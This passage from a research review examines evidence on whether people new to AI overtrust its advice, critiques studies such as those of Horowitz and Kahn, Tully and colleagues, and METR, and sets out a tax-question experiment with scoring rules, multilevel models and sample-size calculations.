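- *Familiarity* (two fifths of the index) covers exposure to AI, from hearing about it in the news to working in AI research.
- *Experience* (two fifths) covers programming and the use of applications, such as translation tools, that participants knew to contain AI.
- *Knowledge* (one fifth) is the score on two quiz questions.

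Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the researchers gave knowledge the smallest weight. One question asked what types of AI there are, and the expected answer was evidently "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning". These are types of machine learning, so a well-informed person could reasonably have chosen "None of the above".

The researchers predicted that people with no AI background would avoid AI advice, people with a little would follow it too readily, and people with a lot would follow it about as often as they should. The table shows their models' estimates of how often people change their answer after AI advice.

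| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn call this a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. But in that effect the lowest scorers make the largest error, whereas here the lowest group relies on AI less than the middle group. The curve is closer to what Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning called the "beginner's bubble" in 2018, in which people become overconfident after learning a little. Horowitz and Kahn didn't ask participants how much they thought they knew about AI, so the survey can't show whether anyone overestimated their own knowledge.

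The fall at the end of the curve is also less certain than the table suggests. For a person with index *x*, the model's estimate is:

change in the log-odds of switching = 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This formula peaks at an index of 0.42 and gives 16% only at an index of 1, which nobody had. At the highest index in the summary statistics, 0.86, it gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. Three quarters of the participants were below about 0.31, where reliance is still rising under the formula. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near an index of 0.22, and then fall. Reliance rises at first in both the formula and the averages, but the fall begins at different points, and few people had scores high enough to settle where it begins.

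### Whether an artifact could produce the curve

The artifact behind the Dunning–Kruger graph can't explain Horowitz and Kahn's curve, because they measured AI background and answer switching separately. Random error in the index of AI background would only flatten the curve. Chance agreement isn't a problem either, because the advice was right in a random half of cases and so contradicted about half of everyone's first answers, regardless of skill.

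Careless answers are a more serious possibility. People who click at random will tend to score near the middle of the index and change their answer half the time. If 17% of the people in the middle clicked at random and nobody at the ends did, switching in the middle would rise from 20% to 25% with no difference in trust. That is a large share, and there is no direct evidence for it. But participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five untimed practice rounds, and guessing would have given them 2.5.

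Even if the curve is real, it doesn't show over-reliance, because the researchers counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. People who do no better than chance also have good reason to accept help from an AI, and the researchers gave some of them more reason by telling them it "has undergone extensive testing".

The appendix has more direct evidence about judgment. Among people who did poorly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that people with more AI background were more sensitive to when they should switch, though again few people scored at the top of the index.

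### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the original survey who had attended university. Their model predicts that cadets would follow wrong AI advice in the easier rounds 8% of the time, and the others 18%. The cadets probably had more chances to be misled, because they were better at the task and wrong advice contradicts only people whose first answer was right.

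The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, and that the cadets were further along the curve. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly revised version of the index, and the others 0.25. But under the original formula, reliance on AI peaks at 0.42, which would put the cadets near the peak. In the combined data, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, although the analysis tested only for a linear relationship and could have missed a hump-shaped one.

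The cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the others. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used a chatbot. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowledge of AI from the effects of skill, military training or the passage of time.

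One difference does suggest that the cadets' trust was better founded. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The other participants hardly responded to this information.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is misleading. They counted 1,592 easier rounds with AI advice for the public group, which should have had about 1,580 in total. They must therefore have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and counted people who kept a correct answer as having rejected the advice.

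### Wanting to use AI and believing it

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know more about AI tend to want to use it less, though most people expect the reverse. They tested AI literacy with two multiple-choice quizzes, one of 25 questions and one of 17, on topics such as how algorithms work and where companies use them. The correlations below are calculated from their published test statistics.

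| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | −.23 |
| 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool over six months | −.28 |
| 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | −.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products | −.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | −.19 |

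The researchers also found that receptivity to AI was lower in countries with more AI expertise, though a comparison of 27 countries is weak evidence about individuals.

Their explanation is that people who don't understand how AI works find it magical and feel awe at what it does. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketing teachers and students, warns that promoting this "magic" may lead consumers to overestimate AI. That may happen, but Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy were more open to using AI even though they rated it as less capable (a correlation of .15 between literacy and perceived capability) and were more afraid of its effects on humanity.

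People can want to use a tool without trusting its output. A student who expects a mediocre essay from a chatbot may still use it to save an evening's work. The scale in the student study combined willingness to use AI with trust in it. Its highest answer was to submit the AI's essay as written, and the next highest was to have the AI write the essay but check the facts first. These answers involve the same desire to use AI but very different levels of trust, and the researchers averaged them into a single score for receptivity. Ratings of AI's ability to compose a song or drive a car don't measure overtrust either, because they don't show how likely people think a particular answer is to be correct.

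Vague or careless answers may explain part of this pattern too. In the study of reported use, the average answer was about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who clicked at random would average 3 and do badly on the quiz, so random answers would create a false link between low literacy and heavier use. General knowledge of subjects such as history and geography also correlated with using AI less (−.24), although it has no obvious connection with AI. But carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the link with AI literacy remained after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, and most of their studies screened out people who failed attention checks.

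It could also help explain the researchers' last study, in which the pattern reversed. People with lower literacy were more receptive to AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humor, but less receptive for tasks that don't. Tully and colleagues say this supports their theory, because AI should seem magical only when it does something that seems human. But if most people prefer a human for the first kind of task and an AI for the second, people with lower literacy would produce the same reversal by answering closer to the middle of the scale.

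### Self-rated AI literacy

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) is an early report of the first law school experiment. After solving the problems with ChatGPT, participants rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire covering their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it. Self-rated technical understanding correlated at .21 with how much people overestimated their score, and at −.06 with the score itself.

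In Aalto University's news item about the research, Welsch said "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Live Science's *The more that people use AI* went further by linking overestimation in its headline to how much people use AI, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

The correlation is too small to support such strong statements. Technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. On average, people one standard deviation above the mean in technical understanding overestimated their scores by about 4.3 questions, and people one standard deviation below it by about 2.7.

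General confidence may also raise both measures, since someone who tends to rate themselves generously will claim to understand AI well and guess a high score. The figures fit this explanation, because most of the correlation comes from higher guesses and little from lower scores. Fernandes and colleagues would have needed to test AI knowledge to find out whether people who really understood AI were more overconfident.

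### Developers who misjudged the time AI saved them

Professional experience in the subject doesn't guarantee good judgment of AI either. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 16 software developers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The developers had moderate experience with AI and had worked on their projects for five years on average. They completed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one.

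The developers forecast that AI would cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The developers hardly changed their minds after working through about 15 tasks each. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who finished in two hours with AI could only guess how long the work would have taken without it. Experience corrects a belief about AI only when it provides a comparison, which ordinary use seldom does.

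The trial shows that domain experts can misjudge AI, but it had no novices, so it can't show whether experts misjudge it less than novices do. The developers were also wrong about how much time AI saved, which is different from believing its outputs too readily. A developer can distrust every line of AI code and still underestimate how long it takes to check.

The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer AI tools. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers from the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

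The true gains were probably larger, because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR considers the results unreliable but believes that developers in early 2026 were gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier.

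Developers also seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will help with, even if they overrate its benefits in general. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a large gain.

Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them remain hard to trust. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suggests that its staff had in mind the earlier gap between perceived and measured productivity. If so, knowing about a specific error made them more cautious, though the survey can't show whether it made them more accurate.

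### What each measure of experience shows

Studies of AI novices reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Pattern | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated literacy | People who rate themselves higher overestimate their results slightly more | Fernandes and colleagues |
| Tested literacy | People who score higher want AI less and use it less, but think it more capable | Tully and colleagues |
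| Mixed index of familiarity, experience and quiz score | Switching to AI advice rises, then probably falls | Horowitz and Kahn |
| Similar mixed index | No straight-line link with following wrong advice | Kahn and colleagues |
| Hours of use | No data | None |

Self-ratings are the weakest of these measures. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) evaluated a workshop on using AI critically. Students' ratings of their own AI skills didn't predict how they managed their use of a language model in a science task or how well they did on it. The workshop also had clearer effects on their behavior than on their self-ratings.

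Tests of AI knowledge avoid the problem of general confidence, but the existing ones cover terminology, technical concepts and regulation more than the errors a user is likely to meet. Someone can know what reinforcement learning is without knowing how often a chatbot gets tax questions wrong. Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't ensure people look for them. *From AI literacy to cognitive AI safety* reports that highly AI-literate users checked outputs selectively, depending on the stakes, the effort required, their accountability and how well they knew the subject.

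None of these studies recorded hours of use. Tully and colleagues came closest by asking how often people had used various AI tools, but the highest answer was "On a weekly basis", so someone who used a chatbot once a week was grouped with someone who used one all day. In that study, people who used AI more often scored lower on the literacy test, so people with more experience using AI could still be novices by test score.

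## How to design a study that would show novice overtrust

None of the experiments above compared what novices and experts believed about an AI's answers with what each group had reason to believe. Questions about income tax would suit such a comparison because people's experience with tax ranges from none to decades of practice, and the law determines which answers are right.

In this study, participants answer questions that each have two possible answers, and state how likely their choice is to be right. They then read a chatbot's answer with a short explanation, state how likely the chatbot is to be right, and give a final answer. Each participant sees 50 chatbot answers, 40 right and 10 wrong.

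### The quantity to estimate

For each person and each chatbot answer:

overtrust = stated probability that the answer is right − probability that the person's evidence warrants

The researchers average this over the 50 answers and then over the people in each group. They estimate the novices' average minus the experts' average. The novices' average must also be above zero. If novices undertrusted the AI by 2 points and experts by 10, the difference would be positive even though neither group overtrusted the AI on average.

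Estimating the warranted probability is the hardest step, because nobody can observe it. It depends on how accurate a person has reason to think the AI is and on what they can tell about the particular answer. The table applies Bayes' rule to the novice and expert from the earlier example, who get 60% and 85% of two-option questions right without help. Both know the AI is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The last column shows what the novice would conclude if they wrongly thought they were as skilled as the expert.

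| Probability that the AI is right | Novice | Expert | Novice who overrates themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it agrees with the person's first answer | 86% | 96% | 96% |
| When it disagrees | 73% | 41% | 41% |
| Average over all questions | 80% | 80% | 72% |

In the first two columns, the average equals the AI's accuracy, as it does for anyone who knows that accuracy and reasons well, even if they can tell little about individual answers. Researchers who tell participants how accurate the AI is can therefore compare each group's average stated probability with 80%, without working out what each person could have noticed. The novice–expert difference in overtrust is then the difference between the two groups' averages.

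This shortcut works over a large pool of questions but can fail on a small one. Ten wrong answers that happen to look convincing to novices would mislead even novices who reason perfectly. The researchers should therefore write about 200 questions and give each participant a random 50.

The last column shows how the Dunning–Kruger effect could distort the results. The novice who overrates themselves is 10 points too confident in the AI when it agrees with them and about 31 points too doubtful when it disagrees. On average, they undertrust it by 8 points. Researchers would report overtrust if they looked only at agreements and undertrust if they looked only at disagreements. To separate errors in judging the AI from errors in judging oneself, researchers can ask participants how likely their own first answer is to be right.

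Warranted probabilities for individual answers are harder to estimate. Researchers could calculate how often the AI is right given a participant's skill, first answer and initial confidence. Dividing the data too finely sets an impossible standard, while dividing it too coarsely ignores clues that participants had. Guo and colleagues treat the two extremes as upper and lower bounds, and choose how finely to group cases by testing the estimates on data they had set aside.

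### When people don't know how accurate the AI is

Users seldom know an AI's accuracy, so a second group of participants should not be told it. But then the researchers have to decide what accuracy these people should have expected. It helps to give everyone the same evidence at the start. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* by showing 577 people ten AI-generated diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. In the tax study, researchers could show participants ten sample answers, eight of them right.

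The researchers must tell participants which AI outputs are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, so they had not learned which model was right.

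Participants who see the same sample of AI answers still bring different experience to it. One simple rule for estimating a success rate is to add one success and one failure to the record before calculating the rate. Someone with no earlier experience who sees eight right answers out of ten should then expect the AI to be right 75% of the time. Someone who had already checked 20 of its answers and found 18 right should expect 84% after the same sample. If both say 82%, only the first overtrusts the AI.

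Researchers can ask about past experience, but few people keep records. Researchers should therefore calculate overtrust under several plausible starting beliefs. A finding of overtrust in this group is firm only if it holds under all of them.

### Measuring skill and changing it

Researchers should recruit people at every skill level, from complete beginners to accounting students, bookkeepers and tax lawyers. They should also record hours of AI use and test each participant's knowledge of AI errors, so they can compare people with similar experience of AI.

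Participants answer 40 questions without AI, separate from the 50 test questions, to measure their skill. If the researchers instead measured skill by final answers on the test questions, a person misled by the AI would look both less skilled and more trusting. Splitting the 40 questions into halves shows how much luck affects the scores. A person who would get 60% right in the long run will typically miss that figure by about 11 percentage points on 20 questions. One half can serve as the instrument for the other, as first-year grades did for Feld and colleagues, so that luck doesn't hide a real link between skill and overtrust.

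The questions must also distinguish skilled people from unskilled ones. When Jones and colleagues tested their 30 two-option questions on 90 students, the average score was 47%, slightly worse than guessing. They had chosen questions that people find hard and argue about, which suits a study of persuasion. In the tax study, novices and experts would get similar scores on such questions. Researchers should run a pilot to check that experts do clearly better than novices on most questions. A few questions should still have a tempting wrong answer, because Dunning expects unskilled people to be most overconfident on these.

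Self-ratings can't replace the skill test. Wolczynski and colleagues reasonably used self-ratings, since they were studying people's sense of their own competence. In this study, that sense affects trust separately from skill, so the researchers should measure both.

Experts and novices differ in much besides skill, including age, income and professional caution. To isolate the effect of skill, the researchers could randomly assign each novice to a short course on either capital gains or rental income, then test everyone on both topics. Each novice will have studied one topic and not the other, and both groups will have spent equal time in class. If a lack of skill causes overtrust, people should overtrust the chatbot less on the topic they studied. The courses must not mention AI, because that could change their trust directly.

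### Three groups and two versions of each answer

The researchers randomly divide novices and experts into three groups. One learns that the AI is right 80% of the time, another sees only the ten samples, and the third gets no AI. The third group answers each question twice, so the researchers can see how often people change their minds without advice.

An experiment with physicians shows why the group without AI matters. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but only some physicians could see them. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians' diagnoses matched it 56.9% of the time if they had seen it and 40.4% of the time if they hadn't. Without the second figure, the first would look like severe over-reliance. The difference could still be chance, because the percentages come from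 only 51 and 47 consultations. The study would have needed about 140 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

A study should tell participants the AI's accuracy, not just warn them vaguely that it makes errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants who had received information about AI errors and noticed some errors estimated that 24.4% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Those who hadn't received this information estimated 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

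Asking people for an answer before showing them advice may change how they use the advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that asking first reduces over-reliance. But Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be rearrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered before seeing an AI's estimate and those who saw it from the start. To check for an effect, the researchers could show the chatbot's answer immediately on a few extra questions and compare the final answers with those of the group without AI.

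Fogliato's experiment also supports asking for both a probability and a decision, because the probabilities people gave did not translate consistently into their yes-or-no predictions.

For each tax question, the researchers should prepare one right chatbot answer and one wrong one, and choose at random which a participant sees. A real AI tends to fail on particular kinds of questions, so its wrong answers differ from its right ones in more than correctness. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) used simulated AI outputs for this reason in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. Random assignment also makes the AI's mistakes unrelated to the participants' own, which is an assumption behind the table of warranted probabilities. The design is less realistic, though, because real AI errors may fall on the questions that people also find hard.

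The two versions should be equally long. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Novices and experts should also judge the same fixed outputs. Using fixed outputs probably makes the chatbot less persuasive than in ordinary use, since Jones and colleagues found that conversations swayed people more than a bare statement of the AI's answer.

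### Paying people to say what they believe

People may give careless or strategic answers when their answers have no consequences. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment rule under which people do best, on average, by reporting the probability they really believe. Many simple rules don't do this. Suppose a person's chance of winning a prize equals the probability they gave to the outcome that turns out to be true. Someone who believes the chatbot is 80% likely to be right would expect a 68% chance of winning if they said so (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but an 80% chance if they claimed to be certain it was right.

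The *binarized scoring rule* removes this reward for exaggeration. If *q* is the reported probability that the chatbot is right, the rule is:

chance of the prize if the chatbot is right = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

chance of the prize if the chatbot is wrong = 1 − *q*²

The table shows the chances for someone who believes that the chatbot is 80% likely to be right.

| Reported probability | Chance of the prize if the chatbot is right | Chance if it is wrong | Overall chance |
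|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting their true confidence gives participants the best overall chance of winning the prize, but a report that is 10 points off reduces that chance by only one percentage point. Lowering a report from 80% to 70% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the chatbot is wrong, which may tempt cautious participants to understate their confidence.

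Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people misreport probabilities more often when they see how each possible report affects their chances of winning. They told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn and asked them to report it back. When students saw their chances of winning, 41.5% of reports were false, and the false ones tended to lean towards 50%. When students were told only that honesty would maximize their chances, 21.7% were false, with no systematic lean. In a study of men's and women's confidence, men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see these chances, but the gap disappeared when they did.

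The same thing could happen to a gap between novices and experts. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are right, and everyone moves their reports a fifth of the way towards 50%. Novices who believe every answer is 80% likely to be right will report 74%. Experts who believe the right answers are 95% likely to be right and the wrong ones 20% will report 86% and 26%, which also average 74%. There is still no gap between the groups, but both now seem to undertrust the AI by 6 points. If only the novices hedge, they will seem less trusting than the experts, which could hide real overtrust.

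Payment may not be worthwhile. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized scoring rule produced larger errors than simply asking people, and that skill at reasoning about probability did not reduce those errors. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a guide by the economist Paul Healy, offers a simpler way to explain the incentives. Participants imagine a list of choices between $10 if the chatbot is right and $10 with a fixed chance, which rises from 0% to 100% down the list. Someone who thinks the chatbot is 80% likely to be right should bet on the chatbot until the fixed chance reaches 80%, and then switch.

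For the tax study, the researchers could use the binarized rule and tell participants that honest reports give them the best chance of winning, without showing them the numbers. They should add a few questions with known probabilities, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag with 80 red balls out of 100. If novices report 74% and experts 80%, the researchers will know that the two groups use the scale differently.

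Willingness to pay is a poorer measure of belief. Anthis and colleagues let people bid for the chance to use the AI tool and win 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after people saw one, three and five errors in ten. For someone indifferent to risk, these bids imply success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. But people had to write their own instructions for the tool, so low bids may reflect doubts about themselves as well as about the AI.

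### Separating bias from discrimination

Once the data are in, the researchers need to separate how much people trust the chatbot in general from how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For the group that knows the AI's accuracy, a simple model is:

stated probability = *α* + *δ* × (*R* − 0.8) + question effect + random error

*R* is 1 if the chatbot's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because 80% of the answers are right, *α* is the person's average stated probability, and *α* − 0.8 is their bias. Discrimination, *δ*, is how much more confident the person is in right answers than in wrong ones. Novices who say 80% every time have an *α* of 0.8 and a *δ* of 0. Experts who say 95% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones have the same *α* and a *δ* of 0.75. Average confidence in wrong answers is *α* − 0.8*δ*, so it depends on both bias and discrimination.

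Both *α* and *δ* should vary between people and depend on skill:

*α* = *α*₀ + *α*₁ × skill + individual difference

*δ* = *δ*₀ + *δ*₁ × skill + individual difference

If *α*₁ is negative, less skilled people have higher average confidence in the AI. If *δ*₁ is positive, more skilled people discriminate better. This is a *multilevel model*, which allows for the fact that answers from the same person, or to the same question, tend to be alike. It also pulls each person's estimates towards what is typical for their skill, which is useful when each person has seen only ten wrong answers.

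The common summary statistics can't show novice overtrust on their own. Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction, so overtrust and undertrust count the same. They measured discrimination by how often confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. This was true about 59% or 60% of the time for people's confidence and 75% to 78% of the time for the models' internal probabilities. The participants never saw those probabilities, so the difference doesn't show that they failed to use the evidence they had.

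The ends of the scale can distort these reports, as they can distort self-estimates. Someone whose belief is 80% can misreport it by up to 80 points downward but only 20 points upward, so if novices report more carelessly than experts, they will look less trusting than they are. Researchers can also use the questions with known probabilities to detect this problem.

### How many people the study needs

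Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between novices who accept 60% of wrong answers and experts who accept 50%. They want an 80% chance of finding it (80% *power*) at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If every response were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. But responses from one person are not independent, since someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept another. If *m* is the number of AI errors each person sees and *ρ* is the correlation between the same person's responses, the number of people needed in each group is:

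384 × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*] ÷ *m*

| AI errors per person | People per group if *ρ* = 0.2 | People per group if *ρ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 384 |
| 4 | 154 | 212 |
| 10 | 108 | 177 |
| 50 | 83 | 159 |

Showing each participant ten errors instead of four greatly reduces the number of participants needed, but showing 50 reduces it only a little further. With a correlation of 0.2, the study needs at least 77 people in each group, no matter how many errors each person sees. A pilot should estimate the correlation, because the required sample size depends heavily on it.

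These numbers are for comparing novices with experts when both use the AI. To remove chance agreement, the researchers must also subtract the gap between novices and experts who work without it. The result includes sampling error from four sets of people instead of two, so each set has to be about twice as large. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.2, this means about 216 people per set, or 864 in all. The second AI group brings the total to about 1,300.

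A study with equal groups would need 108 novices and 108 experts, but experts are expensive to recruit. Extra novices can make up for some missing experts, so 70 experts and about 236 novices would work as well. With 54 experts or fewer, no number of novices would be enough.

The main comparison, between average stated probabilities, costs less. If people's averages have a standard deviation of 12 points, a study with about 90 novices and 90 experts who know the AI's accuracy would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. This comparison doesn't need a group without AI, so it is a better starting point for researchers with little money. A 5-point target seems cautious. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports a calibration gap of 22% for less skilled quiz players and 8% for more skilled ones, although those figures don't isolate overtrust.

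The training experiment needs more data than the comparison of novices and experts. If a course raises accuracy by 10 points, while novices and experts differ by 25, its effect on overtrust may be only two fifths as large as the gap between novices and experts. Detecting an effect that small takes about six times as many people if the trained and untrained groups are separate. Comparing trained and untrained topics within the same person should reduce that number considerably.

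### Rare errors and planted errors

The study gives people far more wrong answers than they would get from a good chatbot. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time makes 0.4 errors in 20 answers on average, and two thirds of participants would see none. At that error rate, with 20 answers per person, the researchers would need more than 1,000 people per group to learn as much about wrong answers as they could from 108 people who see ten errors each.

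Planting extra errors solves that problem but makes the answers less accurate than the chatbot usually is. Someone who rightly thinks a chatbot is 98% accurate will seem to overtrust it by 18 percentage points if only 80% of the study's answers are right. This could explain part of what Steyvers and colleagues found. They selected questions to cover a wide range of the models' confidence, which left the three models with accuracies of 50%, 55% and 63%. Participants who expected the models to perform as they usually do would have looked overconfident.

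In the tax study, participants who are told the 80% figure know how accurate the test answers are. The others should be told that the researchers selected the answers, so the chatbot's general reputation may be a poor guide to their accuracy. The ten samples these participants see should contain the same share of errors as the test.

People may still behave differently when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this with visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that radiologists and airport screeners have the same problem despite their training.

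Rarity seems to change people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say there was none, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift in inclination was 1.8 standard deviations, which may be too high because small studies tended to report larger shifts. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably in either respect.

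Attention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most missed targets to lapses of attention.

For someone checking a chatbot, the wrong answers are the rare targets. Matzen and colleagues tested whether people miss an AI's errors more often when they are rare. People looked for a letter T among similar shapes while a simulated AI drew a box around its suggested target, sometimes boxing the wrong shape when there was no T. They nearly always noticed this error when the AI was right half the time, but significantly less often when it was right 95% of the time, even though they only had to look inside the box.

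Matzen and colleagues also asked people to estimate the AI's accuracy. Among those whose AI was right half of the time, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. Overtrust may have made the first group careless, but carelessness could also have caused their high estimates, because people who overlook an AI's mistakes will think it makes fewer of them. The tax study avoids this problem in the group that learns the AI's accuracy in advance.

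If the findings from visual search apply to reading chatbot answers, the tax study's estimates of discrimination should roughly hold for a more accurate chatbot, but its acceptance rates will be too low. The researchers could measure acceptance rates for such a chatbot by showing another set of participants 49 right answers and one wrong one, and truthfully telling them that the AI is right 98% of the time. Because everyone sees exactly one error, 384 people per group would be enough to detect the same 10-point difference.

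Feedback should stop after the sample answers. In the visual searches, telling people after every image whether they were right made them even more inclined to say there was no target. In the tax study, feedback after each question would also keep changing what participants had reason to believe.

### What each result would mean

Before collecting data, the researchers should state the smallest gap that would matter, such as 5 points, so that they can tell whether the results rule out a gap that large. With 90 people per group and a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would extend about 3.5 points in each direction, so an estimate close to zero would exclude a 5-point gap.

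In the table, the AI is right 80% of the time and participants know this unless the row says otherwise.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Novices' stated probabilities average 90% and experts' 80% | Novices overtrust the AI, and more than experts do |
| Both groups average 90% | Overtrust, but no worse among novices |
| Both groups average 80%, but only experts are clearly less confident in wrong answers | Poor discrimination among novices, without overtrust |
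| Novices switch to wrong answers more often, while their stated probabilities are close to the warranted 73% when the AI disagrees with them | Rational deference |
| Novices follow answers that they themselves rate as probably wrong | Over-reliance without overtrust, perhaps to save effort |
| Novices give more of the AI's wrong answers than experts do, but the gap is just as large without AI | Artifact of chance agreement |
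| Low scorers seem to overtrust the AI when the researchers rank people by their final answers, but not when they rank them by the separate skill test | Artifact of using the same answers to measure both skill and trust |
| Novices average too high only when they don't know the AI's accuracy | Overtrust if it holds under every plausible starting belief; otherwise undecided |
| Novices overtrust the AI more than experts do, but equally on topics they have and haven't studied, although the course improved their skill | Overtrust that probably comes from something other than a lack of skill |
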